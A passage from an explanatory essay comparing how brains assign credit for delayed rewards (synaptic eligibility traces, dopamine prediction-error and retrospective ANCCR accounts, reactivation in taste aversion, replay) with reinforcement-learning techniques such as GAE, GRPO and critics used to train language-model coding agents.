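|---|---|---|
| Striatum, strengthening | Dopamine | Works at 2 s from the start of pairing, fails at 5 s |
| Cortex, strengthening | Noradrenaline | About half the effect at 5 s, none at 10 s |
| Cortex, weakening | Serotonin | Works at 2.5 s, fails at 5 s |
| Hippocampus | Dopamine for about 10 min | Works at about 1 min |
| Hippocampus | Plateau potential | Works from a few seconds before to a few seconds after |

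There is no single biological decay rate, then, and even the shape of the window differs between synapses.

### How cues fill the gap

Animals can learn from rewards that come much later than 2 seconds after an action. In *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, Tripp and Wickens (2024) compare the synaptic window with behavioural experiments in which a reward's effect on learning halves only after a delay of tens of seconds. They attribute the difference to cues that come between the action and the reward.

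Suppose a rat presses a lever, a light goes on, and food arrives 20 seconds later with the light still on. At first, the dopamine neurons respond to the food. By then the traces left by the lever press have disappeared, but the synapses that carry the signal for the light are still active, so dopamine can strengthen them. After many repetitions, the dopamine neurons begin to respond when the light goes on. This response comes within a second or so of the lever press, in time to strengthen the synapses that led to the press.

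Besides a light, the animal's own movements or the feeling of waiting can be cues that predict the reward. When experimenters remove such cues as far as possible, for instance by stimulating dopamine neurons directly instead of giving food, even a one-second delay makes learning worse. This is good evidence that the cues explain much of the difference, rather than a hidden longer trace in the same synapses.

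Filling the gap takes practice. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment, mice that heard tones lasting 2 to 4 seconds and got the water as the tone ended showed no significant learning within the hour, although the groups were small. Yamaguchi and colleagues also list other ways to bridge long delays, including neurons that stay active until the reward and longer traces elsewhere in the brain. Learning after minutes or hours, as in the mice with the grape drink, requires yet another mechanism.

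In the maths example, the rise in the accurate critic's prediction at the substitution had a similar role to the light, though this comparison is an inference.

### How mice find the action that counts

In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) studied credit assignment in mice moving freely in an open box. Each mouse wore a motion sensor, and a program sorted its movements into more than 30 types. The researchers chose one type as the target. Whenever one of fifteen mice made that movement, a light pulse activated its dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds. Ten control mice had neurons that did not respond to the light. The box had no lever or food, so the mice had to find out which of their own movements triggered the dopamine.

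The stimulated mice made the target movement significantly more often after only 10 to 15 stimulations. At this stage they also made similar movements more often and very different ones less often. Movements that usually came within about a second before the stimulation also increased, but those that usually came after it did not, which fits a trace that works only backward in time.

With more stimulation, the mice gave up most of the similar movements and concentrated on the target. Accidental rewards didn't cause the early increase, since the program triggered on the wrong movement only once in nearly 98,000 stimulations. Tang and colleagues suggest that similar movements use overlapping groups of striatal neurons, so dopamine at first strengthens synapses that several movements share.

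In a second, harder experiment, the mice received dopamine only after they had made one target movement and later another, with any amount of other behaviour in between. Fourteen of 15 stimulated mice eventually learned the sequence. Those whose two movements were naturally far apart in time took more sessions. They narrowed down the second movement sooner than the first, since the second came right before the dopamine. Their performance often jumped in the session where the typical gap between the two movements fell below 2 to 4 seconds.

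The mice's own habits determined the gaps, so this is a correlation, but it held when the researchers compared mice after equal numbers of stimulations. Neither the similarity of the two movements nor how often the mice had made them before training explained it. The timing also agrees well with the synaptic window. The distant action seems to get precise credit only once the mice start performing it close enough in time to the dopamine.

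The mice could shorten the gap by making the two movements closer together, but a coding agent can't always do the same. If it has to read a file before planning a repair, and plan the repair before writing and testing it, the reading will stay far from the final reward.

### The trace inside GAE

Gerstner and colleagues note that several reinforcement-learning algorithms, including policy gradients and TD(λ), can take the form of a three-factor rule, with reward minus expected reward as the third factor. Extending this to GAE is an inference, but the algebra is exact.

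Write gₜ for ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the direction that makes token t more probable. With γ = 1, GAE multiplies each gₜ by the sum of the later TD errors, weighted by powers of λ. Grouping the same terms by TD error gives

Σₜ gₜ Âₜ = Σᵤ δᵤ zᵤ, where zᵤ = λzᵤ₋₁ + gᵤ and z₀ = 0.

Here z is an eligibility trace. Each token multiplies the existing trace by λ and adds its own direction. Each TD error then acts like a dopamine signal that turns the current trace into a weight change.

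Suppose three tokens have TD errors of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and λ is 0.5. A GAE program works backward and computes advantages of 0.225 for token 1, 0.45 for token 2 and 0.5 for token 3. In a forward calculation, the TD error at token 2 adds 0.2 to token 2 and 0.1 to token 1. The TD error at token 3 then adds 0.5 to token 3, 0.25 to token 2 and 0.125 to token 1, which brings each token to the same total as the backward calculation.

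However, λ reduces credit with each token, whereas a synaptic trace decays with elapsed time. If an agent waits ten minutes for a test suite to finish, the wait by itself doesn't reduce the credit of its earlier tokens, but almost every synaptic trace in the table would be gone. GAE also gives a TD error its full weight at the token where it occurs, while a striatal spine doesn't respond if dopamine starts at the same time as the activity.

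The two traces differ even more in what they contain. The mark on a synapse shows only that the neurons on its two sides were active together. The vector gₜ records how a small change in each of the network's weights, including those many layers from the output, would have altered the probability of token t. Gerstner and colleagues explain that to match this, a brain would need an error signal tailored to each neuron, which a dopamine burst that reaches all neurons alike can't provide.

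### Keeping a record and knowing what mattered

A synapse needs a trace because its record of past activity fades. A language model's training program stores the transcript, so after the reward arrives it can run the network over the transcript again and compute gₜ as exactly for the first token as for the last. It therefore doesn't need to maintain z during the attempt.

But a complete record doesn't show which token mattered. When the coding agent's patch fails, the transcript contains the misread error message along with perhaps 100,000 other tokens. The gradients show how to make each of these tokens less likely, but the advantages have to determine which ones should become less likely.

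The brain has the same difficulty, because dopamine strengthens every synapse that carries an eligibility trace, including the useless ones. Gerstner and colleagues explain that only synapses whose activity goes along with reward over many trials grow consistently stronger. Tang and colleagues' mice appear to have solved their problem this way, by repeating the target and its near neighbours until the difference became clear. GRPO relies on the same kind of averaging across attempts, since it gives every token in an attempt equal credit.

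Giving recent actions more credit can reduce the number of repetitions needed if those actions are likely to have caused the outcome. This holds for a mouse whose movement triggers dopamine at once, but not for an agent that fails because of a mistake made 60 turns earlier. The argument about the baby and the milk also suggests that a trace should last about as long as the usual gap between action and reward. If that gap is 100,000 tokens, λ has to be about 0.99999, and recent and older tokens again get nearly equal credit.

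Copying the fading directly would mean multiplying a final pass-or-fail reward by 0.95 for every token between it and the token being trained. This would also bias the model toward short outputs. A choice that leads to success 10 tokens later would get 0.60, and one that leads to success 50 tokens later would get 0.08, even if both always succeed. A model that has to check its work before answering could therefore learn to skip the check. The same bias may have helped the mice, since a fading trace favours quick sequences and the mice did bring their two movements closer together.

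The fading in GAE has a different justification because it applies to TD errors rather than to the reward itself. The right rate therefore depends on how long the critic's predictions take to respond to a good or bad step. Engineers can find this delay by testing the critic on completed attempts, but they can't infer it from the two-second window of a striatal spine.

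## What dopamine teaches: prediction errors or causes found in retrospect

A light can bridge the 20 seconds between a lever press and food only because dopamine neurons start to respond to the light. Neuroscientists disagree about what this response means. According to the prediction-error account, the response signals that the animal expects more reward than it did a moment ago. According to the retrospective account, it signals that the light is an event whose own causes are worth learning, because the animal has looked back from earlier rewards and found that the light tended to come before them.

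Most of the recent evidence comes from two laboratories. Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard defends the prediction-error account, and Vijay Namboodiri's group at the University of California, San Francisco, developed the retrospective one.

### How prediction errors carry credit backward

The prediction-error account grew out of Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviews three of the findings. The neurons fired in a burst when the monkeys got juice at an unexpected moment. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light came just before the juice, the burst came at the light instead of the juice. If the light came on but no juice followed, firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due.

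Peter Dayan and Read Montague noticed that a TD error would behave the same way, and their 1997 paper with Schultz made this the dominant theory. An unexpected light raises the predicted value, so the error is positive. Juice that arrives on schedule matches the prediction, so the error is zero. If the juice doesn't arrive, the prediction falls and no reward offsets it, so the error is negative.

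Repeated trials carry credit backward through these errors. Suppose a tone sounds and juice worth 1 arrives three seconds later. The animal keeps a separate value for each second of the wait, and all of them start at 0. Each error moves the value of the preceding second halfway toward its target, with γ = 1 and no eligibility trace. The errors then develop like this:

| Trial | At the tone | 1 s later | 2 s later | At the juice |
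|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

In trial 1, the juice is a surprise, and the error raises the value of the last second before it to 0.5. In trial 2, the prediction jumps when that second begins, and this jump raises the value of the second before it. The errors in every row add up to 1, but over the trials they move toward the tone, which is the first sign that juice is coming. Nothing before the tone could have predicted it, so the error stays there.

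Each step passes credit only to the step before it, so no memory of the tone has to last until the juice. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* demonstrates this in a simulation. A small recurrent network, trained on TD errors alone without an eligibility trace, learned to predict a reward that came a second and a half after a cue. Its predictions got worse as the delay grew to three seconds. An eligibility trace that spans several steps moves credit back faster, as a λ above 0 does in GAE.

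### A circuit that subtracts predictions

To produce a TD error, the brain has to subtract an earlier prediction from a later one. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for where this subtraction happens. They suspected the pathway from the striatum back to the dopamine neurons. Many neurons in the striatum carry a dopamine receptor called D1. If the activity of these D1 neurons represents value, dopamine neurons should respond to changes in that activity.

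The researchers first trained mice by presenting an odour and, half a second after it ended, usually activating dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens with a pulse of light. The pulse activated the fibres about as strongly as a drop of water would. Over days of training, the D1 neurons responded increasingly to the odour, but they did not respond to the dopamine itself, which is how a prediction of reward should behave. The dopamine neurons developed a burst of activity at the odour and a dip when the expected pulse was omitted. Both changes were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

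They then tested the reverse direction in untrained mice, using light to drive the D1 neurons in seven patterns and measuring the effect on dopamine. Each pattern stands for a different way a prediction could change over time.

| Light pulses to D1 neurons | Dopamine response |
|---|---|
| 20 per second, for 1 or 2 seconds | Burst at the start, dip at the end |
| 5, 10 or 20 per second, for 3 seconds | The same, and larger at higher rates |
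| Rising from 0 to 40 per second | Small rise, then a marked dip when the pulses stop |
| Falling from 40 to 0 per second | Large burst, then a long dip |

The D1 neurons followed the light, so the subtraction must happen between them and the dopamine neurons. D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, yet the dopamine burst began within 50 milliseconds. Campbell and colleagues think the D1 neurons silence other inhibitory cells, which lets the dopamine neurons fire.

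The long, steady patterns also provide an estimate of discounting. In continuous time, the TD error without a reward is

dV/dt + (ln γ) × V.

The first term is the rate at which the prediction changes, so when the prediction is steady, only the second term remains. If γ is 1, the logarithm is zero and dopamine should return to its resting level. If γ is below 1, dopamine should settle below that level, and further below when V is larger. The mice showed the second pattern. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second from the firing of single dopamine neurons. An earlier estimate from mice waiting for rewards was similar, at 0.56, but another study had found about 0.9.

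With a γ of 0.53 per second, food 20 seconds away is worth about three millionths of food now, so even a light that reliably predicts it would have almost no value. Carrying credit across such a gap would require dopamine neurons that discount more slowly, and there is some evidence that discount rates vary among these neurons.

The circuit also matters for natural rewards. When the researchers silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug, dopamine neurons responded less to an odour that predicted water and much more to the predicted water. Their response to unpredicted water did not rise. The drug seems to have removed the prediction that dopamine neurons normally subtract from their response to a reward.

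This is strong evidence that the brain can calculate something very close to a TD error, but it is less informative about how the predictions arise. The odour began only a second and a half before the light pulse, which is within the window of a synaptic eligibility trace, so the mice did not need to pass credit back through a chain of earlier predictions. Campbell and colleagues also leave open how well the result applies to natural behaviour, which involves many other circuits.

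### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals learn in the opposite direction, by searching their memory for what came before a reward. Because rewards are much rarer than sights and sounds, this would be less demanding than keeping track of what follows every sight and sound. The model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

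At each reward, the animal checks which recent events are still in memory. It compares how often each event preceded a reward with how often it would have done so by chance. Suppose a mouse has a tone in recent memory at nine rewards out of ten, but at only one in ten moments overall. The difference is 0.8, so the mouse treats the tone as a possible cause. The hum of a fan is in memory at all ten rewards, but also at every other moment, so its difference is 0.

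To act, the mouse also needs to know how likely a reward is after the tone. ANCCR obtains this forward prediction from the backward one with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).

The two conditional probabilities can differ widely. If a mouse hears 100 tones and receives 10 rewards, each just after a tone, then P(cue | reward) is 1 but P(reward | cue) is 0.1.

Once the link between tone and reward is strong enough, the tone becomes what Jeong and colleagues call a meaningful causal target, an event whose own causes the animal should learn. Dopamine signals this status, and the tone can then trigger a search for its own causes. Credit therefore reaches earlier events through a chain of causes, without requiring a value for every second of waiting.

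The more slowly an animal's memory fades, the further back it can search for causes. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, explain that an animal misses early causes if its memory fades too soon, but forms false links if it lasts too long. ANCCR therefore assumes a shorter memory when events are frequent, and predicts that dopamine will then climb steadily as a reward approaches. In mice, dopamine climbed this way during an eight-second tone of changing pitch when the pause between trials averaged 8 seconds, but not when it averaged 55 seconds.

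Jeong and colleagues ran eleven experiments in which they expected the two accounts' predictions to differ, and report that all eleven favoured ANCCR. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals the difference between actual and expected reward, the dopamine response should be largest at the start and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice drank eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sugar is good.

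Another experiment tested the backward relay directly. The mice learned that one cue led to a second cue and then a reward, while the researchers suppressed their dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. In a standard TD model, this suppression keeps the second cue from gaining value, so it has none to pass to the first. But every mouse learned, and the first cue came to trigger a dopamine response. Jeong and colleagues also looked for the gradual shift from reward to cue that the table of errors predicts, and did not find it. Members of Uchida's group had reported such a shift earlier that year, so this point is contested.

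All such tests are difficult because a TD model assigns values to a list of situations, or states, and the experimenter has to guess which states the animal distinguishes. The table above is based on one state for each second between tone and juice and none for the time between trials. A different list can change the predictions. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested TD learning with the usual lists and can't rule out TD learning with every other list.

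### Rarer rewards teach more

ANCCR also predicts how quickly animals learn. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* by playing mice a quarter-second tone, followed about a second later by sugar water. The groups differed only in the pause before the next tone. A mouse counted as having learned once it began licking between the tone and the sugar water.

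| Pause between trials | Rewards needed to learn | Rewards × pause |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 176 | 88 min |
| 60 s | 94 | 94 min |
| 300 s | 16.7 | 84 min |
| 600 s | 8.8 | 88 min |
| 3,600 s | 3.6 | 216 min |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, the mice took about the same total time to learn, however many rewards they received in that time. Removing nine out of ten trials did not slow their learning. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, although it appeared earlier than the licking. The rule failed when trials were an hour apart. It predicted learning after 1.3 rewards, but the mice took 3.6.

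The rule follows from Bayes' formula if its two parts have to describe the same stretch of the past. The ratio P(reward) / P(cue) updates continuously, at a roughly constant speed k. The backward link P(cue | reward) updates only at rewards, which arrive on average once every I seconds. If each reward changes the link by a fraction α, its speed of change is α/I. Setting the two speeds equal gives

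α = k × I.

With ten times the interval between rewards, each reward must therefore change the link ten times as much.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with a 60-second pause but only six trials a day learned no faster per trial, so fatigue or a full stomach did not explain the result. Keeping them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after the last trial did not help either. Playing extra tones of another pitch during the ten-minute pauses did not slow learning. Giving two helpings of chocolate milk in each pause slowed it only slightly, to 12 trials. A rule that counted all rewards alike would have predicted about 27.

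The most surprising result concerns partial reinforcement. In one group, the tone still came about every minute, but only half of the tones led to sugar, so the interval between rewards doubled. These mice learned after 45 rewards, compared with 94 for mice that got sugar after every tone at the same interval, so both groups needed about the same number of tones. When only one tone in ten led to sugar, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, compared with four in the group that got sugar after every tone but waited ten minutes between tones.

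The mice that learned the link with a 50% chance of reward ended up licking less than half as much as mice that were always rewarded, but both groups had about the same dopamine response to the tone.

This result also bears on a third view, set out in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, that learning depends on how much a cue changes the expected rate of reward compared with the overall rate in that place. Burke and colleagues argue that such theories predict no saving under partial reinforcement, because leaving out half the rewards lengthens the cue time and the waiting time per reward equally. But they note that a version in which rewards trigger the calculation might fit.

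An ordinary TD model could not reproduce the interval rule with any of the settings that Burke and colleagues tried, but it came much closer when they let its learning rate grow with the interval. On a standard measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, the ordinary model scored 445.5, the adjusted model 352.7 and ANCCR 347.2. The adjusted model still needed somewhat more total time at long intervals and missed the final size of the dopamine response. Burke and colleagues object that the adjustment is arbitrary, because TD learning updates at every moment and has no special reason to wait for rewards. That is a fair objection to the theory's elegance, but changing the size of the learning steps closed most of the gap in fit, so most of it does not bear on whether dopamine signals an error.

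The timing of the dips is harder to explain with the standard theory, under which a missing reward should produce a negative error as soon as the tone predicts sugar. In the mice with a 50% chance of reward, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dips at missing rewards appeared only after about 107. A TD model might explain the delay if it learns that sugar follows the tone before it learns when the sugar arrives.

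### The dispute over unannounced rewards

Psychologists have long known that responses to a cue weaken if rewards also arrive without it. Delivering these extra rewards is called contingency degradation. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to test ANCCR. Mice learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time and that odour B never did. Many other trials had neither odour nor water.

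The researchers then added extra water to the empty trials, again 75% of the time. In one group the extra water came without warning, and in another a new odour, C, signalled it. Both groups got the same amount of water, and in both, odour A now preceded only half of the rewards instead of all of them. A simple backward count therefore predicts that both groups would lose the same amount of interest in odour A. The most common forward measure of contingency, the chance of reward with odour A minus the chance without it, predicts the same because it fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups.

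In the group that got the extra water without warning, licking and the dopamine response to odour A both fell sharply. In the group for which odour C signalled the extra water, licking stayed the same and the dopamine response fell only a little.

TD learning can explain this through the value of waiting. The response to odour A is the value just after the odour minus the value just before it. Suppose these values are 0.6 and 0.1 at first, a jump of 0.5. If extra water may arrive at any moment, the value before the odour rises, say to 0.3, and the jump shrinks to 0.3 even though odour A predicts water as well as before. If odour C always announces the extra water, the mouse knows before any odour that water is still a few seconds away, and discounting keeps the value of waiting lower than when the extra water comes unannounced.

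The explanation works only if the model has the right states for the pause between trials. A model with no such states predicted no change in either group, and one with a perfect clock predicted a similar drop in both. The best model had two states, an early one in which no trial is near and a late one in which the next trial could start at any time. In this model, the mouse grows more confident that it is in the late state as the pause goes on. The licking was consistent with this. After odour B, which meant that no water would come for a while, mice in the group with unannounced water stopped licking and then slowly resumed. Qian and colleagues also trained artificial networks using only odours, rewards and TD errors, and these developed similar states on their own.

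Namboodiri's group replied in Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They argue that the mice may have treated odours A and C as two examples of an odour that comes before water. In their account, this general link stays intact as long as an odour comes before every reward, and it protects what the mice learned about odour A, but water delivered without an odour weakens it. They point out that Qian and colleagues' mice learned about odour C unusually fast, which suggests that the mice had carried over what they knew about odour A.

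With this addition, ANCCR also fits the result. Both explanations therefore depend on an assumption about how mice group their experiences. TD learning needs suitable states for the pause, and ANCCR needs the two odours to merge. Qian and colleagues' experiment rules out the plain backward count, but not the retrospective account as a whole.

Licking may also be a poorer guide to value than both groups assume. In Qian and colleagues' model, the value after odour A stays the same when unannounced water is added to the empty trials, yet the mice licked less. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, published in March 2026, reports that licking in such experiments varies with the average dopamine response and not with value. If dopamine drives licking directly, a drop in licking doesn't show that the mouse has learned to expect less.

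### Erasing a memory with rewards

The 2026 study by Jeong and colleagues also tested a prediction where the accounts differ more clearly. If a tone stops leading to sugar, mice soon stop licking, but they start again within a few trials once the sugar returns. In ANCCR, this happens because the backward link changes only when a reward arrives. Without rewards, P(reward) falls to zero and the mouse stops responding, but it still remembers that sugar comes after the tone. It loses that memory only if it receives sugar without the tone.

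Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar, until it stopped responding. A second group also heard tone A without sugar, but these trials alternated at random with tone B, which still led to sugar. After a period in which neither tone led to sugar, the researchers restored the original rule. The first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned.

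In another group of mice, the researchers used light to suppress dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed tone B. The mice still drank the sugar normally. Later they relearned tone A quickly, so the rewards had not erased its link to the sugar. Control mice, which received the same light but had no light-sensitive protein in their neurons, relearned slowly. Dopamine at the reward thus seems necessary for weakening the link between the reward and an absent tone.

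A supporter of prediction errors could reply that the suppression pushed dopamine below its resting level and that the mice also responded less to both tones. To them, the sessions may have felt like a period without worthwhile rewards, much as they did for the first group. In some prediction-error models, animals then store a new memory for the changed situation and keep the old one for later. None of the versions that Jeong and colleagues simulated explained all of their results, but they acknowledge that the failure with suppressed dopamine might come from details of the model they used.

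They therefore separated the two experiences in time. Mice first had five daily sessions of tone A without sugar, like the group that kept its memory, and then had sessions of tone B with sugar. If the mice had stored the old memory away during the first five days, the later rewards should not have changed it. But the mice relearned tone A slowly and tone B quickly. Rewards that arrived more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A still weakened its link to sugar. This is the best evidence so far that rewards can revise what an animal has learned about cues that are no longer present.

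### Prediction errors without TD learning

Byrnes argues that dopamine could signal prediction errors even if the brain doesn't do TD learning. He believes that some brain circuits learn by reinforcement and others by supervised learning, in which a circuit receives the correct answer after the fact and adjusts its output to match. One of the supervised circuits, in his view, learns to predict upcoming reward. Subtracting its output from the actual reward gives a prediction error without training one prediction on the next. He takes the idea from PVLV, a model by the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, and concludes that perhaps "no part of the brain is doing TD learning after all".

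One of his reasons is that in experiments like Schultz's, the response to the light rises faster than the response to the juice falls, whereas he expects a TD error to rise at the light as fast as it falls at the juice. The mismatch is even larger for the step-by-step version in the table, where the error at the juice has fallen to a quarter before the tone causes any error. He also notes that dopamine neurons vary, and that some fire at unpleasant events. He adds that animals without dopamine in the forebrain stop searching for food but still eat what someone puts in their mouths, which suggests that dopamine has a role in motivation as well as learning.

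Byrnes presents the essay as exploratory, and in January 2023 he added a note that it contains important errors, mostly in how it maps the ideas onto brain anatomy. It also predates Campbell and colleagues' experiment, in which the response to D1 neurons closely resembles a TD error. His argument remains useful because it separates two easily confused questions, whether dopamine signals an error and how the brain learns the prediction used to compute that error.

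### What each account would mean for a critic

The dispute is unsettled, and both sets of results could be right, because the circuit study concerns how activity in the striatum becomes a dopamine signal, while the interval rule and the erasure experiments concern what a reward changes in memory. None of these studies is about language models, so the comparisons that follow are inferences.

If the prediction-error account is right, animals train their predictions on later predictions, as a critic does with bootstrapped targets. The table shows that without an eligibility trace, credit moves back only one step per trial, so a critic with a separate value for every token would need 1,000 rounds to carry a final reward across 1,000 tokens. A real critic shares its weights among all positions and can learn faster. The mice learned about a first cue while their dopamine was suppressed from the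 second cue onward, which suggests that animals may not rely on this step-by-step process alone.

Byrnes's proposal resembles a critic trained on Monte Carlo targets, because the training target is the observed outcome rather than another prediction. The resemblance is loose, since his circuit predicts rewards that are about to arrive, while a critic may have to predict a reward 100,000 tokens away.

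Under the retrospective account, one would start from the successes. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 pass the tests. It reproduced the bug before editing any code in 80 of the passing attempts and in 200 attempts overall. The backward link, the share of passing attempts that reproduced the bug first, is 0.8. Multiplying it by the ratio of the base rates of success and reproduction, 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, gives a predicted chance of success after reproducing the bug of 0.4. Counting forward gives the same answer, 80 out of 200, so looking back adds no information when the transcripts are complete.

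The two methods adjust differently when conditions change. If stricter tests cut the passes to 50, and the agent reproduced the bug in 40 of them, the backward link is still 0.8. Only the ratio falls, to 0.25, which lowers the prediction to 0.2. An ordinary critic has no separate number for the overall success rate, so it would have to lower its predictions throughout the transcripts. But the critic learns from every failed attempt, whereas the backward link changes only after a success, which is a serious disadvantage when successes are rare. Neither calculation shows that reproducing the bug caused the success, because the agent may do it mainly on easy tasks.

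Copying the interval rule would be risky. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed, and engineers give each success ten times the weight of a failure when they train the critic. The critic then minimizes its weighted squared error by predicting 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53, instead of the true 0.1. ANCCR avoids this mistake because the larger steps affect only the backward link, and Bayes' rule then accounts for the low success rate. A critic trained directly on final rewards has no such correction.

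## Recalling earlier events when the outcome arrives

According to the retrospective account, an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for what came before. The evidence for ANCCR comes from behaviour and dopamine, not from recordings of the search itself. Zimmerman and colleagues recorded something close to such a search in single neurons in the mice given the grape drink. Half an hour after the drink, the illness signal reactivated the neurons that had responded to the flavour.

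### The same neurons during the drink and the illness

The grape flavour was new to one group of mice. A second group had drunk it on four earlier days without harm. After the drink and the injection, only the first group learned to avoid the flavour, while the second still preferred it to water.

To find where the brain links flavour to illness, the researchers mapped a protein that marks recently active neurons. Parts of the amygdala, a deep structure known for its role in learning about threats, responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one during the drink, the illness and the test days later. A small group of hindbrain cells, called CGRP neurons, signals illness to the central amygdala. When the researchers activated these cells with light 30 minutes after the drink, without an injection, the mice learned to avoid the new flavour but not the familiar one.

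The researchers then implanted probes in the central amygdala and recorded about 138 neurons per mouse. Each mouse could drink the new flavour from one port and water from another. The researchers then moved it to a different chamber, so that reminders of the drinking place could not explain later neural activity. After 30 minutes there, they activated the CGRP neurons or injected lithium chloride.

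They were testing three explanations of how a flavour could become linked to an illness that comes so much later.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent firing | Flavour neurons stay active until the illness | Almost all became less active when drinking ended |
| Reactivation | Flavour neurons go quiet, then fire again during the illness | They fired again, far more than other neurons did |
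| Recruitment | The illness activates other neurons, which later join the response to the flavour | Other neurons responded little, and their response did not predict a stronger reaction to the flavour later |

The reactivation followed each bout of CGRP stimulation so closely that a direct input explains it better than a slow change in how the mouse felt. A program trained to recognize the flavour from neural activity during drinking repeatedly detected the flavour during the stimulation, but rarely detected water. Lithium chloride had the same effect in normal mice. In mice without CGRP neurons, it no longer preferentially activated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned poorly.

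When tested days later, the flavour neurons that had responded most to the CGRP stimulation reacted more strongly to the flavour than they had at first, while those that had responded little or not at all hardly changed.

The causal evidence for the illness pathway is strong. Activating it is enough to produce the aversion, and suppressing its connection to the central amygdala during the illness weakened learning but did not abolish it. The evidence that reactivating the flavour neurons builds the memory is only correlational. The manipulations changed the whole illness signal, so they can't show whether a mouse would still learn the aversion if it felt ill but its flavour neurons were not reactivated.

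### How novelty narrows the candidates

The new flavour activated 34% of the recorded neurons and water 11%. In a separate experiment, a familiar flavour activated 17%. The illness signal therefore has about twice as many neurons to reactivate after a new flavour as after a familiar one. This bias makes sense because a food that the animal has eaten safely several times is unlikely to be poisonous. When a flavour became familiar without any illness, the amygdala's response to it shrank and came to resemble the response to water.

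Something must still mark the flavour neurons while they are quiet. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that an enzyme called PKA does this, because it can make neurons more excitable through a chain of slower changes. A new flavour raised PKA activity for tens of seconds, while a familiar one barely affected it. Tens of seconds is far short of half an hour, so the slower changes would have to last longer, which the researchers presume but did not measure. If they are right, reactivation relies on an eligibility trace rather than replacing it.

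The mice tasted only one new flavour before the illness. If they had tasted two, novelty could not have distinguished them, and Zimmerman and colleagues do not settle how specific the reactivation is. This is an inference, but novelty would also be a weaker guide for a coding agent, which can easily fail because of a routine command that worked in a hundred earlier attempts.

### Reverse replay

The hippocampus can also replay past events. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. When a rat pauses after running along a track, these cells can fire again in reverse order, retracing the whole path in a fraction of a second.

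Working through events in reverse order assigns credit efficiently. In the earlier example of a tone followed three seconds later by juice, the tone had no value until after three trials. Suppose the animal instead updates its values in reverse after the first juice, again moving each one halfway toward its target. The last second gets a value of 0.5, the one before it 0.25 and the first 0.125, so the tone gains value after one trial instead of three. A GAE program gets the same benefit by starting at the end of the attempt.

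This calculation shows only what replay could do. *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference* (Deserno, Moran and colleagues, 2021) cites recent work linking reverse replay to learning about choices other than the latest one. To show that replay causes this learning, an experiment would have to block replay of one path and find that only learning about that path suffers.

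### Working out a hidden choice afterwards

Deserno and colleagues studied people who could identify the cause of a reward only after the fact. Their 62 volunteers played a treasure-hunt game on two days about a week apart. On one day they took levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and on the other a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was given on which day.

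The players first memorized where four vehicles went. Each vehicle visited two destinations and shared each with one other vehicle. On most turns, players chose a vehicle and could find a coin at either destination. On every third turn, they chose a pair of vehicles, and a ghost secretly picked one of the two.

Suppose the pair is a green car, which visits the forest and the highway, and a yellow car, which visits the forest and the desert. The forest appears first, and the player learns nothing from it because both cars go there. When the highway appears, the player can deduce that the ghost picked the green car.

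If a coin turns up at the highway, a player who makes this deduction should come to value the green car more than the yellow one. The researchers tested this with later choices in which the map gave no reason to favour either option, such as the green car against a crane that also visits the highway. With levodopa, a coin at the second stop increased choices of the ghost's vehicle by about 9 percentage points more than choices of the rejected one. With the placebo, the difference was −2 points, indistinguishable from zero.

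Because each person took both substances in a balanced order, this is good evidence that levodopa caused the change. Levodopa had no detectable effect on simple learning from rewards or on planning with the map. But the change was modest, and a second direct test, based on coins at the first stop, showed no effect of the drug. A statistical model fitted to all the choices did show an effect for both stops. An earlier study with the same task found the preference without any drug, but the direct tests here did not clearly reproduce that result with the placebo.

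The mechanism is even less certain. Levodopa raises dopamine throughout the brain for hours, unlike a brief burst at the moment of reward. Deserno and colleagues speculate that reverse replay or working memory carries out the inference, but they did not record brain activity.

### HCAPO: scoring actions with the outcome in view

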